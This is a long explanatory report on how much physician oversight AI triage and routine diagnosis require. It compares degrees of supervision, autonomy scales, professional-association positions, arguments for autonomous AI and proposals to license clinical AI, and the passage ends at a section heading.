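# How much physician involvement is needed when AI handles triage and routine diagnosis

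## The steps of triage and diagnosis, and the degrees of physician involvement

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where the patient should get it. Routine diagnosis means naming the likely cause of a common complaint, or reading a standard test, where established guidance exists. Physicians, nurses and telephone advisers have long shared this work. Software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of it too. It interviews a patient in ordinary language, estimates the urgency and proposes a diagnosis. Clinics, developers and regulators have quite different answers to how much a physician must still do, and at what point in the patient's care.

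A shortage of physicians drives much of the interest in using AI for triage and diagnosis. The US Health Resources and Services Administration projects a national shortage of 141,160 full-time physicians by 2038, with gaps in 30 of 35 specialties, as Advisory Board (2026) reported. But such projections vary considerably. The agency's earlier figure was 187,130 for 2037, according to *The National Physician Shortage* (2025), while the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) put the 2036 gap between 13,500 and 86,000. Patients are already using AI tools. In Rwanda, a national service called babyl used AI to help triage patients in almost 3.9 million consultations from 2019 to 2023, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026). Patients in England sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October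 2025, up from 2.7 million in October 2023, through systems that increasingly use AI to route requests before a clinician sees them.

### From symptom to diagnosis

A 34-year-old woman, for example, has had burning urination since yesterday and now has a mild fever. She most likely has a bladder infection, which a short course of antibiotics usually cures. But the fever raises the possibility that the infection has reached a kidney, which calls for different treatment and can become dangerous. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a British comparison using written cases, found that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both overestimated the urgency of a kidney infection, while the National Health Service's online symptom checker rated it correctly. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single written case. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage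 Application* tested an app with real walk-in emergency patients and found that it overestimated the urgency of urinary problems less often than that of headache or back pain.

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop in which a clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis and goes back for more information if needed. The clinician can stop once there is little enough doubt to choose the next step in care, even if the diagnosis is not certain.

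The loop usually starts with the history: when the burning began, whether her back hurts, whether she could be pregnant, and what medicines she takes. AI takes histories well in text. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE system, built on Gemini 2.5 models, interviewed 100 patients of a Boston clinic before their urgent care appointments. Physicians rated 98 of the transcripts and marked the past medical history as inadequate in two and the medication history as inadequate in one.

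The next step, which may overlap with the previous one, is to judge urgency, such as whether the patient can wait until tomorrow or needs to see someone today. Symptom checkers with fixed rules have made this judgement for years, and chatbots now make it too. The Boston study is a poor guide to this step because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care.

The physical examination has to happen in person. A clinician taps the woman's back below the ribs, since pain there points to the kidney, and notices how ill she looks. She can take her own temperature at home but cannot reliably do the rest. Robots may eventually do some of this work. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, argue that a machine needs a separate kind of permission to act on a patient's body, and that competence alone should not be enough to get it. They would limit the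 machine's authority according to how recoverable its failures are: whether staff can detect and interrupt a failure, whether they can reverse or make up for the harm, and whether the harm stays within bounds. Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice.

An AI can choose a urine test and, where the clinic's software allows, order it. Primary care clinicians also sometimes struggle to choose tests, reporting uncertainty about which laboratory tests to order in roughly 15% of diagnostic encounters, according to the National Academies. The woman can collect a urine sample herself, but a blood test requires someone to draw her blood.

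Machines have gone furthest in reading results. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, contrasts two systems that read medical images. IDx-DR diagnoses diabetic damage to the retina without a clinician re-reading the image. The other system flags brain scans with possible bleeding so that radiologists look at them sooner, but the radiologists still make the diagnosis.

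Next, someone has to identify the cause of the symptoms. Clinicians work from a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain them. In Boston, AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. But for 52 of the 98 patients analysed, this diagnosis was itself a clinician's presumption that no test had confirmed, so the figures partly measure agreement between AMIE and the clinicians.

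Telling the patient her diagnosis includes telling her how certain it is. AMIE presented its list as possibilities to discuss at the appointment. Follow-up is needed because a urine culture takes a day or more to grow, and if the bacteria resist the antibiotic, someone must change the prescription. Software can send the reminder and interpret the reply. If the woman does not reply, a person may have to go and find her.

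### Sensitivity, specificity and the two triage errors

A triage tool can under-triage patients, sending them to less urgent care than they need, or over-triage them, sending them to more urgent care than they need. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 people, of whom 100 need urgent care.

| | Need urgent care | Do not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool sends to urgent care | 90 | 180 |
| Tool sends elsewhere | 10 | 720 |
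| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool correctly does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. The tool under-triages 10 people and over-triages 180. Only a third of the 270 people it sends to urgent care need to be there. A more cautious setting would catch some of the 10 missed people but over-triage more than 180. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports that the American College of Surgeons has suggested accepting 5% under-triage and 25–35% over-triage for injured patients. This reflects a judgement that missing an emergency is far worse than wasting a bed.

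Percentages of this kind mislead when the denominator isn't stated. The 10 under-triaged people are 10% of those who needed urgent care but 1% of everyone. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap across 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, where nurses sort arriving patients on a five-level scale. Judged against the care patients went on to receive, triage was too low in 3.3% of visits and too high in 28.9%. But sensitivity for critical illness was 66%, so triage missed about one in three critically ill patients.

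Definitions of "safe" also vary. Alamoudi and colleagues describe a Finnish symptom checker that under-triaged 17.2% of patients compared with a nurse's assessment but scored 97.6% for safety, because its evaluators counted milder under-triage as safe.

### One patient, seven degrees of involvement

If an AI interviews the woman with burning urination, the next step depends on where in the process the clinic involves its physician.

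At the closest degree of involvement, the physician makes the decisions with advice from the AI. The AI sends its summary and list of likely causes to a physician, who examines the woman at eleven o'clock and chooses the treatment. Physicians in the Boston study received AMIE's transcript this way, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had no chance to read it before the visit.

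Under approval before release, the AI drafts the diagnosis, the prescription and a message to the woman, and she receives none of it until a physician accepts it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE built for this arrangement. One software agent conducts the interview while another checks each reply and removes any advice specific to the patient. The system then writes a structured note and drafts a message. The physician reads both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or follows up with the patient directly. The physician can do this at any hour, which saves time, but the woman has to wait for her answer, and nobody has tapped her back. Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients.

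Live supervision removes the wait. The woman hears the AI's assessment at a quarter past nine while a physician watches the exchange and can stop it. In Boston a physician followed every conversation over a video link, with instructions to step in if the patient seemed at risk of harming anyone, became distressed by the AI, faced possible clinical harm or asked to stop. Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations. They spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE's statement to a patient that a past operation was still to come. Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole interview, so it suits a trial better than a service meant to relieve a shortage. The French company Alan uses a looser variant. Brodeur and colleagues report that a physician there must rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

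With review afterwards, the AI tells the woman that she has a bladder infection and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. A physician reads her case and all the others that evening. If the AI has missed a kidney infection, she has spent a day on what may be the wrong drug before the physician calls her. Live supervision would have given the physician a chance to stop the mistake, but later review only allows the physician to find it and limit the harm. The delay matters more for a stroke, which cannot wait even a few hours, than for a kidney infection, which often can.

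A clinic may have physicians review only a sample of cases. If they read one in twenty, there is a 19 in 20 chance that no physician ever reads a given patient's case. Sampling can protect future patients by revealing, for example, that the AI handles fevers badly, but it does little for that patient.

Under escalation only, a physician sees a case only when the AI or a fixed rule passes it on. A clinic might send every patient with urinary symptoms and a fever to a physician. This woman would then see one the same morning, while a woman with burning but no fever would get her antibiotic from the AI alone. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division, in which the AI acts by itself on a defined subset of cases and supports the clinician on the rest. This arrangement depends on the rule and the information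 it is given. If the woman owns no thermometer and reports no fever, the rule will not send her to a physician.

At the lowest degree of physician involvement, the AI diagnoses, prescribes and follows up on its own, and the patient sees a physician only if she seeks one out. IDx-DR works without a physician for only one step, reading a retinal image. PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology, still described fully autonomous prescribing as hypothetical after its November 2025 workshop on blood-pressure treatment.

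### The A0 to A4 scale

IDx-DR shows the difficulty of calling a whole product "autonomous": the word fits one step and leaves the rest of the patient's care undescribed. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale that avoids this by classifying a task paired with an action, within the workflow where a clinic uses it. Applied to the woman's infection, the levels might look like this:

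| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The AI explains what can cause burning urination |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The AI suggests to the physician that a bladder infection is likely |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The AI prepares a prescription, which a physician must authorise |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The AI issues the prescription itself, within set limits |
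| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The AI manages her recurring infections over months and adjusts its approach |

The most important boundaries are those between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the AI begins to prepare something that a computer system can carry out, such as an order, and a person must give explicit and informed authorisation for that case before it is released. At A3, that authorisation is no longer required.

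The same software can operate at different degrees of physician involvement. If the clinic's system holds each prescription for a signature, prescribing is at A2. If an administrator switches off the hold, prescribing is at A3, even though the AI is unchanged. Within one visit, the AI may also advise on the diagnosis (A1), draft the prescription (A2) and book the urine test on its own (A3). *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* starts from the same idea and proposes that institutions split a workflow into tasks and set the review of each according to its clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, the time pressure and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context.

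PHTI's rival scale has four levels, from assistive AI to full autonomy, and is easier to remember. For blood pressure, a Level 2 tool recommends a change of dose for a clinician to approve, while a Level 3 tool tells the patient to change the dose and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. The line between these two levels is close to the A2–A3 boundary. Neither scale is sufficient on its own, however. A3 would cover review of every case afterwards, review of a sample, and review of escalated cases only, since in each the AI acts without a physician's approval of the case, yet they offer the woman very different protection. Live supervision is also hard to classify, because a physician is present but authorises nothing. An A-level therefore needs an accompanying statement of who checks and when. Liu and Liu treat higher levels as optional, and whether different assessors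 would give the same task the same level remains to be tested.

### Physicians and other clinicians

The reviewer in these arrangements does not have to be a physician. "Clinician" also covers nurses, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and, in much of Africa, clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after shorter training than a physician's. Nurses assigned the urgency levels in the Californian emergency departments. At the Boston clinic, nurse practitioners see urgent care patients without direct physician oversight, while resident physicians must agree on their plans with a senior colleague, although they hold medical degrees.

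Supervision of these other clinicians is loose and uneven. Vedadi and colleagues found that it follows no standard protocol and varies by country, role and even the supervising physician's preference. Some settings require a physician's signature on prescriptions, tests or referrals. Requiring AI to have "the same oversight as a nurse practitioner" could therefore mean a physician's signature on every prescription or almost no physician contact.

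The choice of which clinician checks the AI's work also affects the physician shortage. Preliminary modelling by the AAMC with the research organisation RAND suggests that shifting tasks to other staff could greatly reduce the shortage of primary care physicians, with less effect in other specialties. Physicians also don't necessarily perform better than other clinicians on every task. When Vedadi and colleagues had clinicians take histories under the same restrictions as the AI, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career physicians on many measures, possibly because they had more years of practice and were more familiar with this style of interview.

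## Three answers to the question

Physicians' associations mostly say that a physician must decide or approve each case. In the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three coauthors expect that AI working alone will soon give better care than a physician, even one using AI. Several scholars of health policy and law would let AI act alone on some tasks but not others, and would supervise the system as a whole more than each patient's case. On the A0 to A4 scale, the associations would stop at A2, where a person authorises every action. The other two groups would allow A3, though they disagree about why and about what a developer should have to prove beforehand.

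### A physician decides or approves each case

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should enhance human intelligence and not replace it, according to the AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine*. In June 2026 its House of Delegates voted to seek laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to the resolution reprinted in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). The AMA summed up its June policies by calling AI an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". It also wants physicians to lead any use of AI in health care, as Pierce reported in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. In November the AMA added that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, and its announcement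 drew "a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine.

"At the direction of" can be read strictly or loosely. A physician could direct an AI by approving every prescription, or by signing one protocol for all women with burning urination and no fever, much as nurses give vaccines under standing orders. The rejection of autonomous decisions favours the stricter reading. But in October, Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reported the AMA's position that agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, "must earn clinical authority through evidence". This implies that a system could one day hold some authority. Refusing AI a physician's licence does not necessarily rule out every delegated task.

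The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, took a similar position in a 2024 policy paper. According to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024), the college held that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making. Elsewhere the college refers to decisions by "physicians and other clinicians", which would let a nurse practitioner do the reviewing. The AMA refers to "the physician-led team".

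Neither association opposes AI as such. In a March 2026 AMA survey, 81% of physicians said they used it in their work. But only 17% of those users had it help with diagnosis, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

The AMA set out its reasons in a framework that it published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026. They wrote that tasks will change with technology, but that the physician's responsibilities for human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology stay "remarkably stable". John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Most people probably would not, but chest pain can be an emergency that needs a heart tracing, blood tests and people in the room,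 so the example is little guide to how a bladder infection should be handled. Whyte also wrote, in an article that Henry quoted in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, that patients must be able to trust that the technologies influencing their care have "meaningful oversight". That is a good reason for oversight, though not obviously for oversight of every case, since people trust home pregnancy tests without a physician checking each result.

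Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard made a more careful argument in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They start by conceding that AI can already match or exceed physicians at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026), though many physicians would dispute this.

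But even after a diagnosis, choosing tests, treatment and follow-up means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and Parsons and Rodman hold that this decision has no single correct answer. Suppose the woman with burning urination and a mild fever has a one in five chance of a kidney infection. If she lives ten minutes from a hospital and has nobody to watch her children, she might reasonably start an antibiotic and call tomorrow if she feels worse. If she lives three hours away, she might reasonably want someone to examine her today, even though the probability of a kidney infection is the same.

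Guidelines do not remove the difficulty, because they rest on trials whose participants often differ from real patients, who may have several illnesses, difficult circumstances, or goals that the trial never measured. Parsons and Rodman therefore argue that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation". They also think that having to answer changes the decision. A clinician who will bear the consequences "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again will think about how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. Software can improve the information behind the decision, but it cannot be accountable for the result, however accurate it becomes.

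By this argument, a physician's approval before release is not enough. Parsons and Rodman hold that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in how it turns out. A physician who accepts forty drafted prescriptions in an hour has hardly reasoned about them. In another respect the argument requires less than the AMA does, because it concerns treatment more than diagnosis. An AI that told the woman she probably had a bladder infection and left the treatment to a physician would meet most of its requirements. Triage is harder to classify, because telling someone she can wait until tomorrow accepts a small risk on her behalf, even though it sounds like a judgement of fact.

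The claim about stakes is the most open to challenge because it is about how people behave, and stakes may push them in the opposite direction. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means extra documentation, a worried patient to reassure and, if the AI was right, liability for a late cancer diagnosis. The endocrinologist has a great deal to lose, which creates pressure to order a biopsy they believe the patient doesn't need.

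The AMA has an interest in the answer because it represents the physicians whose work is in question. Parsons reported no financial interest, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

### AI alone gives better care

Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued nearly the opposite in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026). Two of the four could profit if the argument is right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Neal Khosla has said that Curai was founded to prove that AI could outperform people at medicine's core cognitive work, as Southwick reported in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). These interests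 don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check how much each step depends on evidence and how much on forecasting.

The argument begins with five cognitive tasks at which, the four authors hold, generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians:

- eliciting medically relevant information from the patient
- establishing a differential diagnosis
- specifying diagnostic tests
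- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

Gathering information, listing possible causes and choosing tests make up most of triage and routine diagnosis. The list omits the physical examination, and Emanuel and colleagues accept that current robots cannot perform procedures such as surgery and colonoscopy. The treatment task is worded so that an AI succeeds by following guidelines, whereas Parsons and Rodman think a good physician often has reason to depart from them. The two papers largely agree on whether AI can diagnose, but they differ on what a good treatment decision is.

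The next step in the argument is a prediction that the gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill (deskilling). The example given is endoscopists whose performance without AI declined after they had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

The next claim, which has angered physicians most, is that when AI alone is better at a task than people alone, adding a person to check its work makes the result worse. The claim is based on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, at least 20 of them in medicine, and a review of 52 clinical studies. Part of the proposed explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and overrule a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency seems strongest among highly trained experts.

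Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose it sees 10,000 patients and makes 10 mistakes. A physician reviews every case and catches all 10, but also changes 2 in every 1,000 correct decisions to wrong ones. That leaves about 20 errors, twice as many as the AI made alone. If the AI is right only 90% of the time, it makes 1,000 mistakes. A physician who catches half of them, and overrides correct decisions at the same rate, leaves 518 errors, or slightly more than half as many as the AI made alone.

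Physician review reduces the number of errors only if the physician catches more than he or she introduces, which becomes harder as the AI improves because there are fewer left to catch. This arithmetic is correct, but it does not show where today's systems fall between 90% and 99.9% accuracy. It also counts all errors as equal, although catching one case of sepsis might justify twenty needless changes of antibiotic.

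The paper also draws an analogy with chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 AI alone had surpassed the best teams of people and machines. But chess players see the whole board and know who won, whereas a patient may not mention her fever and a clinic may never learn that its diagnosis was wrong.

The conclusion is more cautious than the argument's reputation suggests. The authors expect superior autonomous AI to be ready by 2030 for "some, maybe many, workflows", and they conclude that this prospect is "unsettling but seems probable", as quoted by epocrates. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that adversarial tests still reveal unpredictable behaviour, and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including studies of one intermittent heart-rhythm disorder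 and of cases with atypical features. Emanuel also wants hospitals to keep physicians who can work without AI, in case a cyberattack or power cut disables the computers.

Outside reactions varied. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the central claim unproven because the studies did not involve real-world medicine. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, saw reason for caution in medicine's long experience of trying to improve quality. Vinay Prasad, another physician, thought it "absolutely possible" that AI alone would do better, and was surprised that anyone would disagree. Emanuel accepts that studies in real clinics are needed but blames their absence on missing rules for regulation, liability and payment. The problem is somewhat circular, because regulators want evidence before they write rules for autonomous care, but researchers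 cannot gather that evidence without rules.

Alon Bergman, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a separate argument for AI alone that holds even if AI is no better than a physician. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, he noted that some rural clinics have lost most or all of their physicians, and their patients wait weeks or drive for hours. AI that assists physicians can help those who remain see more patients, but the number of clinicians still limits the total. Requiring a physician to approve each case would therefore leave some patients with no care, when AI might have given them reasonably good care. The fair comparison for these patients is between AI and the care they would otherwise get. Bergman concludes that substituting AI for clinicians on a defined part of care is the only approach that actually expands capacity.

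"Only" is too strong. If a visit takes fifteen minutes and approving an AI's draft takes three, each physician can serve five times as many patients. There is still a cap, but it is much higher, and nurse practitioners could raise it further. However, a three-minute approval leaves little time for the reasoning that Parsons and Rodman require.

AI-only care may also be unfair. Robert Wachter, a physician and author of *A Giant Leap*, a book on AI in health care, expects it to become medicine's "economy class", with physicians aided by AI as the highest tier. Emanuel and his co-authors reply that AI alone will provide better care. If Wachter is right, poor and rural patients would get the worse care, though it may still be better than what they have now. Distance also limits how much AI can help them. If an AI correctly tells a woman to have her kidneys examined today, the advice does little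 for her if the nearest person who can examine her is three hours away.

### Delegate task by task and supervise the system

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, propose a licence for clinical AI. They think the shortage of physicians creates urgent demand for AI that decides about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Existing rules suit such systems badly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, according to Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. A language model can discuss any complaint a patient brings, and its developer may change it every few months. That makes it more like a clinician, who needs a licence, than a device.

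Bergman explained to Penn LDI how the licence would work for an AI giving primary care in a rural clinic. Before seeing patients, the AI must take the three-part exam that US physicians have to pass, along with any relevant specialty exams, and score at or above the median of recent human candidates. This is probably the easiest stage, because exam questions mostly include the relevant facts, while a patient may leave them out.

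The AI then works in the clinic under supervision, as a new physician does during residency, and has to perform adequately on a set number of patients while clinicians review the cases. Bergman did not give the number, which determines how rare an error the review can rule out. If an AI handles 500 patients without missing an emergency, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. Across 20,000 patients a year, that would be 120 missed emergencies. Ruling out rare errors takes thousands of supervised cases or a deliberate selection of difficult ones.

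An AI that passes gets a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. Routine cases could end with the AI, which would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope. The AI would probably interview the woman with burning urination and suggest a urine test, then pass her to a clinician because of the fever. Even without the fever, she would need a clinician to authorise the antibiotic. Unlike a general permission to practise, the licence would have the same AI work at A3 for one task and A2 for another.

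The licence would expire after one or two years unless the authorities renewed it, and monitoring would continue throughout. Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, funded by developer fees. The office would certify competence against a national standard, and specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and medical training would help set the benchmarks. States would decide matters like scope of practice and supervision. Each clinic or hospital would also have to test the AI on its own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over. Bergman's example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning tool for severe infection.

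Others have suggested variations. According to Penn LDI's summary, Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing in November 2025, with powers to suspend or revoke a model's licence and a public database of disciplined models. In *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*, Pearson reports that Julia Hinckley, Penn LDI's director of policy strategy, would keep the FDA's assessment before a product reaches the market and have state medical boards continue the oversight. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, divides licences into three classes and four levels of autonomy. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed.

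The comparison with a physician's licence is imperfect because every copy of a model has the same faults. When a medical board suspends a careless physician, it protects that physician's patients, and other physicians keep working. A single fault in a model can harm patients in a thousand clinics at once, and suspending the model would leave all of those clinics without it. But a developer can correct every copy together, which no medical board can do with physicians. After a correction, it is unclear whether the changed model still counts as the one that passed.

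The licensing scheme sets out how an AI might earn the right to act alone. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives a reason for not depending on the clinician, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. He begins with faults in the AI systems. One algorithm could detect pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's environment instead of signs of disease. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the race of the patients in their data, so poor performance in minority groups could easily go unnoticed.

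Federal agencies and hospitals both try to catch such problems, but in Price's account they end up relying on the clinician at the point of care to catch what they miss. Clinicians are poorly placed to do this. Many know little about how AI fails, and studies have found that they often miss a flawed model's mistakes even with tools meant to explain its output. Better teaching may improve their knowledge, but it will not give rushed clinicians more time or cure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Underfunded clinics have the least time and the fewest support staff, so they rely most on clinicians to catch errors, even though clinicians there are least able to do so.

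Price would therefore give clinicians clear, limited roles for now, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test AI as an independent tool that can work where medical expertise is scarce, with experts auditing random samples of its work afterwards. He and Emanuel both distrust case-by-case review, Emanuel because he thinks AI will be so good that physicians will make its results worse, and Price because he thinks AI can be badly flawed and that clinicians will not notice. If Price is right about the flaws, removing the clinician before testing improves would remove a weak safeguard without replacing it.

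Toro-Tobon and colleagues agree with much of Price's account of the problem. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This recommendation depends on what Toro-Tobon and colleagues call a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably detect the errors of complex AI systems. Their main objection is that relying on this review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to physicians. They argue against treating the clinician as a failsafe, but it doesn't follow that AI should act alone, since a hospital could accept their whole argument and respond by giving reviewers more time or buying fewer AI tools.

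Emanuel signed both *JAMA* papers, and they appear compatible. Both argue that AI should eventually make some clinical decisions without a physician reviewing each case, that current regulation is unsuited to this, and that testing must happen in real care. They also fit together in sequence, since the licence proposal describes how a system would gain permission and the August paper predicts how well such systems will perform once they are good enough to deserve it. Emanuel told Southwick that regulation, liability and payment must be settled before AI can spread widely.

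They are harder to reconcile on the value of human review. Under the licence, clinicians review the AI's cases during its probation and take over any that look serious. According to the August paper, physicians who correct a superior AI will probably make its work worse. Probation can still be justified if its purpose is to measure the AI rather than to improve each patient's care. But reviewers who are less accurate than the AI will mark some of its correct decisions as mistakes, and a good system could fail its probation as a result. The AI would need to be judged by what happened to patients, at least where that can be known. Handing over serious cases is easier to defend, since those patients often need an examination or a procedure that software cannot perform.

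### Where the answers part

Some of the disagreements are about facts, and studies could settle most of them:

- How well AI performs with real patients. Emanuel and his August co-authors extrapolate largely from simulated cases, while Price expects some systems to fail outside the places where developers built them. Parsons and Rodman could accept almost any level of accuracy without changing their conclusion.
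- Whether a reviewing physician catches more errors than he or she creates, how serious each sort is, and how the balance changes as AI improves.
- Whether clinicians who must answer for the result make better decisions or only more defensive ones.
- Whether AI can recognise the cases it should hand over. The licensing scheme relies on this more heavily than either of the other answers.
- Whether physicians who mostly review AI's work will keep the skill to do it well. If they don't, case-by-case approval will become weaker over the years even if the rule stays the same.
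- What patients would get if the law required a physician for every case, which might be a short delay in a city and no care at all in a remote district.

Other disagreements are moral, and better data would narrow them without ending them:

- Whether a better average result is enough, or whether each patient is owed a person who has thought about her case and will answer for it.
- Whether good treatment means following the guideline or fitting the patient's own goals, and who should choose the risks she runs.
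- Whether AI must do better than a good physician, a typical physician or the care a patient would otherwise receive. The licensing scheme takes the median human candidate as its examination standard, while the argument from empty clinics could justify a lower one.
- Whether AI-only care for people without a physician is acceptable if richer patients keep theirs.
- Whether a death caused by AI counts for more than a death caused by a physician. Emanuel expects the public to be "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine", but a policy that follows this feeling could cost lives if AI makes fewer fatal errors.
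- Whether responsibility for an AI's mistake should fall on the clinician who accepted it, the institution that deployed the system or the company that built it.

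## What would count as an acceptable outcome

Two people can agree on every fact about an AI's performance and still disagree about whether it is good enough to work without a physician. One may compare it with the best clinician available, and the other with a six-hour wait to see anyone. They may also measure different things, or disagree about how many unnecessary hospital trips are acceptable to catch one heart attack in time. Even people who agree on a standard need data from a great many patients to find out whether an AI meets it, because the worst harms are usually rare.

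### Compared with whom

Telephone triage is a good example because several kinds of clinician do it. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* compares them using 1,294 recorded calls made to two Danish out-of-hours services in late 2016. A panel of physicians judged that general practitioners had under-triaged 7.3% of their callers to a clinically relevant degree, compared with 6.1% for physicians from other specialties and 3.7% for nurses using decision-support software. These figures include mistakes that were unlikely to have severe consequences.

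Imagine that an AI takes over the calls and the same panel puts its rate at 5%. Whether it passes depends on the standard:

| Standard | Under-triage rate | AI at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Typical GP | 7.3% | Passes |
| Best available clinician (a nurse with software) | 3.7% | Fails |
| What the caller would otherwise get (no advice until morning) | Not measured | Probably passes |
| Fixed ceiling of 1% | 1% | Fails |

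In 10,000 calls, the AI would under-triage 500 people, against 730 for the GPs and 370 for the nurses. A region would therefore make 230 fewer such mistakes if it replaced its GPs with this AI, but 130 more if it replaced its nurses. The nurses under-triaged less than the GPs, which is a problem for any rule that takes "the best available physician" as its standard. But they also over-triaged 9.1% of callers to a clinically relevant degree, significantly more than the GPs did.

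The typical physician is a natural standard when patients have no say in which physician they get. But in the 21 Californian emergency departments that Sax and colleagues studied, the worst department's rate of under-triage was three times the best department's. An AI that matched the average would improve triage in some of those departments and worsen it in others. The typical physician is also changing, because physicians increasingly use AI.

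Like Bergman, participants in PHTI's workshop felt strongly that AI should be compared with the care patients get today. Only about half of patients receive the care guidelines recommend, and only one in four Americans with high blood pressure has it under control. For triage, the alternative is often the patient's own guess. Naved and Luo, in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, cite a study in which patients chose an inappropriate place of care 60% of the time.

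A weakness of this standard is that it falls as services get worse. A health system that lets its rural clinics decline makes it easier for an AI to qualify as their replacement. An AI that a region adopts for people without a physician may also spread to people who have one, although nobody has compared it with the care they were getting. The workshop's partial answer was to set the baseline locally and add a minimum level of safety that applies everywhere. Participants did not agree on how much evidence to require. A large teaching hospital might expect proof that the AI is no worse than its own staff, while a clinic whose patients have few alternatives might accept less.

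### Limits that human services set for themselves

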